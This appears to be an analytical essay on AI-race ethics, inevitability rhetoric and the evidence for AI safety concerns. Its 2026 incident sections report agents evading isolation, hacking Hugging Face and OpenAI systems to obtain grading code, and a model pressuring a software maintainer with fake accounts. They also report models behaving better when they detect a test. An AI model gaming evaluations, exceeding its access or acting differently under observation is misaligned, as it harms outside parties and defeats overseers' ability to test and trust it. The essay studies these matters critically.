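Estimates of how much one person's refusal to work on AI matters differ a good deal. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that leading companies have plenty of brilliant applicants, so refusing a job doesn't slow them down at all. Drago thinks AI is unusually short of talent and cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one researcher, who turned it down. Companies don't offer that much for somebody they can easily replace. Both may be right, since Halberstadt is writing about able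 engineers in general and Drago about the few who make the largest advances.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, its progress is proportional to their work, and the replacement for one who leaves is 90 percent as good. The company then works 0.01 percent more slowly, which delays it by about four hours over five years. If this company determines when the world gets superintelligence, and the risk is falling at the rate the table gives after five years of ordinary effort, four more hours of preparation would save about 50,000 lives on average. If superintelligence would end all death, the same delay would also lead to about 30,000 deaths. Neither number is a serious estimate, but the example shows that a tiny effect on the date can matter, and that it could be good or bad.

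In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a well-known test case for the moral question. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Someone who judges only by consequences will probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

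Most people share that view in simpler cases. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had a second driver ready. Drago likewise compares blaming incentives for one's actions to the excuse of following orders.

Even if only consequences matter, George's reasoning excuses fewer people than it seems to. It works for George because he would do less harm than his replacement. A researcher who would make AI more capable as quickly as the next applicant, and no more carefully, can say at most that taking the job makes no difference.

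The excuse that leaving would achieve nothing also applies to only one person at a time. A company can replace one researcher out of 1,000 with somebody nearly as good, but it probably couldn't replace 500. If each of the 500 stays for that reason, they miss what they could achieve by leaving together.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

This became a practical question in autumn 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, was quitting the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in the race to build self-improving AI. Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, cited Coxon's resignation as the reason for speaking out that week.

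On 8 October Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admits that he used to play down the danger so that he could continue research he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model.

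Bengio also rejects the two usual reasons for racing, that China must not build advanced AI first and that each company trusts only itself to use the technology well. He thinks no company is ready to build AI safely, and neither is China or the United States. But he grants that there are "real reasons to continue", especially the information and resources that insiders have. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. That doesn't make him wrong, and it means he can offer jobs to people who leave AI companies.

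Others have instead joined AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Halberstadt thinks that anyone who turns down a job in alignment leaves it to an equally able person who doesn't care about extinction. Insiders can also influence decisions, and a resignation attracts more attention than a refusal to apply. Halberstadt advises people to announce, before they start, what would make them leave.

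That advice addresses part of Bengio's worry, because people who stay for years can get used to almost anything. It doesn't address another objection Halberstadt reports, that a company needs some alignment work before it can sell a model. Safety researchers may therefore speed up the company they hoped to restrain.

The most detailed defence of staying is *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that careful people, companies and countries must stop even if their rivals do not. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen. The fallback is for companies that take alignment seriously to get ahead, pause together for as long as their lead lasts, and use that time to study systems just short of superintelligence. They would release a system only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. Nobody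 could carry out this plan if all the careful people had left.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this amounts to open racing. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys conclude that they should build dangerous AI as fast as they can. The two plans differ at the end, when Alexander's companies are supposed to stop, but outsiders can't tell them apart until then, and by that time stopping would be harder than ever. Alexander replied that a pause by everyone was still the first choice, and used analogies to defend joining the race as a lesser evil. Pace (2026) disputes those analogies in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

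Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world needs a fallback and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks moderate efforts to get companies to stop would probably help the fallback too, and that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a middle course in which a company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. If the pause fails, the company loses some time but not its whole position, so the objection that others would build superintelligence anyway is much weaker. Irving admits that a conditional promise requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do. Still, a company can try such a pause now, whereas Alexander's plan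 gets its first real test when superintelligence is almost ready.

Whether an individual should stay at an AI company depends on their job. Bengio's case is strongest for people who make models more capable, since the purpose of their work is speed and they can't claim to do it more carefully than a replacement would. Someone who can delay a release has a better reason to stay, at least until the company overrules them on something serious.

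### Predictions that help to come true

Drago argues that people who call an outcome certain don't act as if they believe it, since if they were right, they would not need to do anything. Marx described the workers' revolution as a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. Calvin taught that God had already chosen who would be saved but kept preaching. Mechanize declares full automation inevitable and is recruiting people to bring it about.

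A determinist can use Chrysippus's reply. Calvinists hold that preaching is one of the means God uses to bring the chosen to faith, and Mechanize can similarly regard its recruiting as one of the means by which automation arrives. Its founders can add that they are only trying to make it arrive sooner. The charge of inconsistency therefore fails. But if recruiting helps bring about automation, so does each engineer's decision to join, and engineers who decline may change when automation comes and what it is like.

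Whether a forecast of a race can help to cause one depends on what the rivals want. In the prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, since building is always the better choice. But suppose both governments fear losing control of superintelligence, so that shared restraint is worth 4 to each, building alone 3, building together 2 and holding back alone 1. If a government thinks there is a chance p that its rival will build, then

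value of building = 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

value of holding back = p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Building is the better choice for a government whenever p, the chance that the other government will build, is more than one half. Two governments that each put that chance at 60 percent will both build, and two that each put it at 40 percent will both hold back, even though they want the same things in both cases. A forecast that both will race is therefore enough to make them race if they believe it.

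Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect what people do. Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI after deciding that nobody could stop AI. In a statement that Bengio quotes, Coxon described fatalism among his former colleagues, who "have accepted that the whole race is happening" and concentrate on making their own work as safe as they can. This is one man's account of why other people stayed, and they might give different reasons.

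Governments may face a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this produces a "lock-in", because governments need a return on the money they have invested and have promises to keep.

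### How AI's leaders and critics write about the future

Several researchers have examined the language itself. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words), both essays from autumn 2024. It uses critical discourse analysis, which means reading a text closely for its assumptions, emphases and omissions.

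Barkett finds the same four techniques in both essays. Each man says he is not a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, and each acknowledges risks but keeps his story optimistic. Each also implies that companies like his are indispensable, while saying little about their commercial interests. Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so their shared position probably explains part of the resemblance, though imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. Two essays are a small sample, and Amodei has since asked the industry to slow down.

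*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) covers 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as supporting or opposing it and compared the totals. In a simplified version, a text with 30 supporting and 10 opposing sentences would score 20.

The executives differed widely. After the launch of ChatGPT, their texts diverged further and, on the whole, became more favourable to the doctrine. The main favourable story combined promises of utopia with claims that progress is inevitable. Executives also often mentioned a risk and then proposed more technology as the answer. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as a rough guide for choosing passages to study, not as a measure of what anyone believes.

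Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse one text from each of three camps: Andreessen's manifesto; a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. They conclude that all three camps, including the critics, treat AI's path as predetermined. They add that scholars who study present harms can encourage "a different fatalism", in which the harms are so deeply rooted that regulation seems futile.

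Their own readings only partly support this. They find that DAIR does not consider AI inevitable and wants communities to be able to refuse it. The remark about fatalism comes from their review of other scholars' work. MIRI does write with great certainty about what a misaligned superintelligence would do, but it also calls for governments to halt or strictly control development, which would make no sense if nobody could do so. MIRI is predicting what will happen if someone builds superintelligence under present conditions, and a person can be completely sure of that without believing that building it is inevitable.

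None of these studies tested readers. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both say their methods can't show how an audience responds. To find out, researchers could give some people Altman's essay and others a version without the talk of inevitability, then ask both groups whether they would support a law to slow AI down.

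## How well founded the safety concerns are

Talk of inevitability would do little harm if advanced AI were safe. Critics accuse optimists of dismissing well-founded concerns, which is true only if the concerns are well founded and optimists do dismiss them. Both need checking, because optimists might have good answers to a serious concern, or they might dismiss one that has little support.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Scott Alexander argued about the risk of an AI catastrophe in the autumn of 2026. Pinker had ridiculed the idea of AI catastrophes in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Alexander, who criticized Cowen's essay in 2023, estimates the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience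 vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologized for any offence but still called most of the extinction scenarios preposterous. Alexander replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) in November.

They disagree less than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, notes that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. (Alexander does think that if alignment research falls short, the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.)

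### Pinker's four arguments

Pinker bases his scepticism on four arguments that go back to *Enlightenment Now*. One is that his opponents treat intelligence as a single scale of power that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

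Alexander replies that his argument doesn't require anything so ambitious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He cites studies of rats and other animals in which different mental abilities tend to go together. He sees the same pattern in AI, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training.

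Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker already doubted that AI would get much smarter. In 2022 the two men joined a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage this, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

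Pinker was wrong about the pace of progress in the same direction each time. His point about mechanisms has held up better. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any human, using a weakness that another program had found. A system can be superhuman at a task and still have a weakness that a person would not have, which is not reassuring for anyone who has to rely on it.

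The part about experiment is the strongest. A new drug takes years to test on patients, however clever its inventor, so an AI could not invent everything overnight. Hanania, a writer who discussed alignment with Pinker by email, makes a related argument that intelligence has diminishing returns. These are good reasons to expect superintelligence to transform the world more slowly than in some of the scenarios, but weaker reasons to think it would be safe, because a system doesn't have to know everything to do great damage.

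Pinker's second argument is that intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not supply them. He says people want to dominate one another because of natural selection, and nobody has to build that desire into a machine. Safety researchers agree that intelligence and goals are separate, which is partly why they worry. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it has more information, money and computing power and is not switched off. It might therefore seek these things even if it has no desire for power itself, a problem researchers call *instrumental convergence*. Alexander adds that training can leave a system with goals its builders never intended. Pinker's argument counters the fear that machines will naturally want to dominate people, as they do in films, but it does not address this version of the worry.

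Pinker also thinks the scenarios contradict themselves. In the best-known one, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it uses human bodies as raw material. Pinker asks how a machine could be brilliant enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what its owner meant. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but it does not apply to those in which the machine understands them and does something else, like an employee who knows the expense rules and cheats anyway.

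Pinker argues that engineers develop technology gradually, test it and add safeguards, so they would never hand control of the world to an untested machine. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports this view. But his argument depends on the tests being safe and revealing what developers need to know, and the events of 2026 gave reasons to doubt both.

In November Pinker added that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, which he regards as insurance against an apocalypse. An AI that killed power station staff would soon shut itself down. According to Robbins, Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves. In *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped to write, the AI spends months covering the prairies with factories and solar panels before it kills anyone. This protection is real today, but it will last only as long as machines need people to maintain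 them.

### What a one-in-four chance means

Pinker calls estimates of the chance of extinction "moods with decimal points". He also remarks that 2027, the year the forecasters had considered most likely, was only six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because 2027 was their guess for when AI would far surpass human ability, and in the scenario Pinker quotes, the extermination comes in mid-2030.

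Pinker's deeper objection is to the form of the argument. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear extinction start from a few assumptions and reason abstractly from them, adding one dubious assumption after another. A conclusion that depends on all of these assumptions can be much less likely to be true than any one of them.

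*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute MIRI, sets out the steps fairly clearly. It argues that AI's abilities are not capped at the human level, that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. A reader might give each step the same probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

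| Confidence in each of the four steps | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

Someone who is 70 percent sure of each step ends up close to Alexander's estimate, and a modest change in confidence changes the total a lot, so Pinker is right to distrust the precision. But a reader who gives each step a 50 percent chance still gets 6 percent, which is higher than the acceptable risk in Jones's model for 10 percent growth when γ is 2. To conclude that the risk is negligible, a sceptic needs a strong reason to reject at least one step, and a general suspicion of multi-step arguments isn't enough. The four steps also cover only one kind of disaster, and leave out people using AI to kill on purpose.

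### Two incidents from July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test, not stealing the answers.

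Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes an OpenAI account of how, on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI later called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

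The victim was a company that had no part in the test. The damage was nothing like the catastrophes that Alexander fears, and METR found no plan to take power. But the agents' behaviour is a small, real example of instrumental convergence. Information about the scoring was useful for scoring well, so hundreds of agents looked for it in places they had no right to enter.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, concludes from another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal, that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed another sceptic, who thinks the real risks are something other than extinction. Much of this is persuasive, since better security would have stopped these attacks whatever anyone believed about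 superintelligence. But ordinary security staff don't have to plan for hundreds of intruders who start inside the building and organise themselves. Keeping capable agents under reliable control is also much the same short-term remedy for the mundane dangers as for extinction.

The other incident happened in the same month, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

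Its investigators then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When they told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. But it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is the best available evidence against Pinker's claim that a clever machine would not make such crude mistakes, because the model could often recognize the harm but attacked anyway.

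Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). An optimist can fairly reply that the testers had removed safeguards that a customer would normally face. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that developers can correct such faults. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere, and the investigators could not easily separate this effect from a real improvement.

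### Reassuring findings and how long they last

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed that claim in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. This is an important point in the optimists' favour, because METR has no product to sell and had just spent months studying AI systems that misbehaved.

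METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

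METR's finding is reassuring only as long as models aren't competent enough to get past weak safeguards, and AI companies are working hard to make them more competent. An optimist could therefore cite the review as a reason not to panic in 2026, but not as evidence that models twice as capable will be safe.

There is a better test of the biological weapons risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. On this evidence, a chatbot that can pass a biology exam does not make a beginner a competent biologist. Much laboratory work is manual skill, which people learn slowly and mostly by practice.

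The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models had not made such weapons easy to build. However, so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group would have needed about 14 successes, nearly three times the other group's total, for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from separate tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 (a substantial help). The trial tested beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

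### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. It asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. A different group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. The second question covers only one way AI might cause the outcome, so its median should have been the same or lower. The researchers evidently did not have precise probabilities in mind.

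A later survey suggests more concern. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher now. That is likely after the incidents of 2026, but his guess is not a survey result.

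People who know how to build AI may still be poor at predicting its effects on society. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent. The superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, and the gap barely narrowed after months of discussion. This is the strongest expert evidence for Pinker's view, although the superforecasters turned out to have made a mistake like his. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

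In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety. The experts fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

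Critics can use Field's study as evidence that sceptics have not heard the arguments they reject. The evidence is suggestive, but the sample was small, and people who are already worried may know more because they have more reason to read about safety. An expert may also know an idea without knowing its name. Pinker could add that knowing more about safety arguments doesn't show they are right, just as theologians' knowing more theology than atheists doesn't prove that God exists. The study does weaken the common inference from experts' lack of concern to the weakness of the arguments, because an expert's lack of concern is little evidence against an argument the expert has never considered.

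### Three grades of concern

Safety concerns about advanced AI differ widely in how much evidence supports them. Some describe things that AI systems have already done, some extend trends that researchers can measure, and others depend on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

| Grade | Concern | Evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in real systems | Agents break out of their limits and attack outsiders | The incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute | Harm so far has been limited |
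| Shown in real systems | Chatbots encourage vulnerable people's delusions or despair | GPT-4o's flattery and the Character.AI lawsuits | Developers can fix particular faults |
| Supported by trends | Models become dangerous before anyone can tell whether they are safe | METR's review, and models that recognize tests | Methods of testing may improve too |
| Supported by trends | AI helps amateurs make biological weapons | Models keep improving at biology | The 2026 trial found no significant effect |
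| Conjectural | Superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone | Theoretical arguments and expert opinion | Several uncertain steps, and no precedent |

A conjectural concern may still be correct. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. The atomic bomb was a conjecture for the next few years, and it proved correct. But the engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 about tiny machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth, and forty years later nobody has come close to building one. Both predictions came from plausible reasoning, and nobody could have settled either by counting past disasters.

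Some concerns about AI now have more evidence behind them. When Pinker wrote *Enlightenment Now*, an AI system that deceived people and worked around its controls was hypothetical. By 2026, investigators were examining the records of systems that had done so. This should raise confidence in the theory that predicted such behaviour, since the prediction could have failed. But it does not show that the theory is right about extinction. An agent that steals grading code gains a local and temporary advantage over its testers, which is far short of the ability to defeat every government on Earth.

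Concerns with different grades also justify different responses. Developers have no excuse for ignoring the concerns in the top two rows, whatever they think of Alexander's odds. A concern that rests on a trend justifies spending money on better tests before the trend reaches a dangerous point. The extinction argument is too uncertain to justify any measure that might itself cause a disaster. It still justifies a good deal of research and some delay, because the possible loss is so large and several of the people who know the technology best take the argument seriously. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates of the risk by Geoffrey Hinton, 10 percent within twenty years and more than 50 percent overall. The gap between them is a reason to distrust both numbers, but not to treat the risk as zero.

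### Whether optimists ignore the concerns

Some proponents of accepting advanced AI plainly dismiss the safety concerns. Andreessen said the idea of a murderous AI belonged in films and never estimated the risk, and the White House responded to Amodei in September by calling the danger a hoax.

Others question the motives of those giving the warnings. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the threat to humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander makes the good counterargument that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the heads of those companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. He goes too far when he adds that frightening people would be a very stupid way to sell a product, since AI Now plausibly argues that such warnings attract customers.

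Critics of the safety warnings also face suspicion. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) claims that industry insiders and political groups are promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI, but concedes that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. Alexander accused Pinker of endorsing claims that people fear AI because they are men or have unconventional lifestyles. Pinker replied that he had never criticized Alexander publicly and that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. These disputes do not affect whether a capable model will do what its developers intend.

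The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responded directly to the safety concerns by criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They chose it because people who worry about AI have no standard text, and this one came closest. They complain that it offers vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a reasonable objection to the book's certainty, but any case about superintelligence must rely partly on theory, because nobody can observe one before somebody builds it.

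Pinker and the founders of Mechanize have therefore not ignored the safety concerns. But they argue mostly against the risk of extinction, which is the concern with the least direct evidence and the easiest to make sound absurd. They say much less about METR's worry that developers may not notice when their models stop being safe, and that worry would remain even if they were right about extinction.
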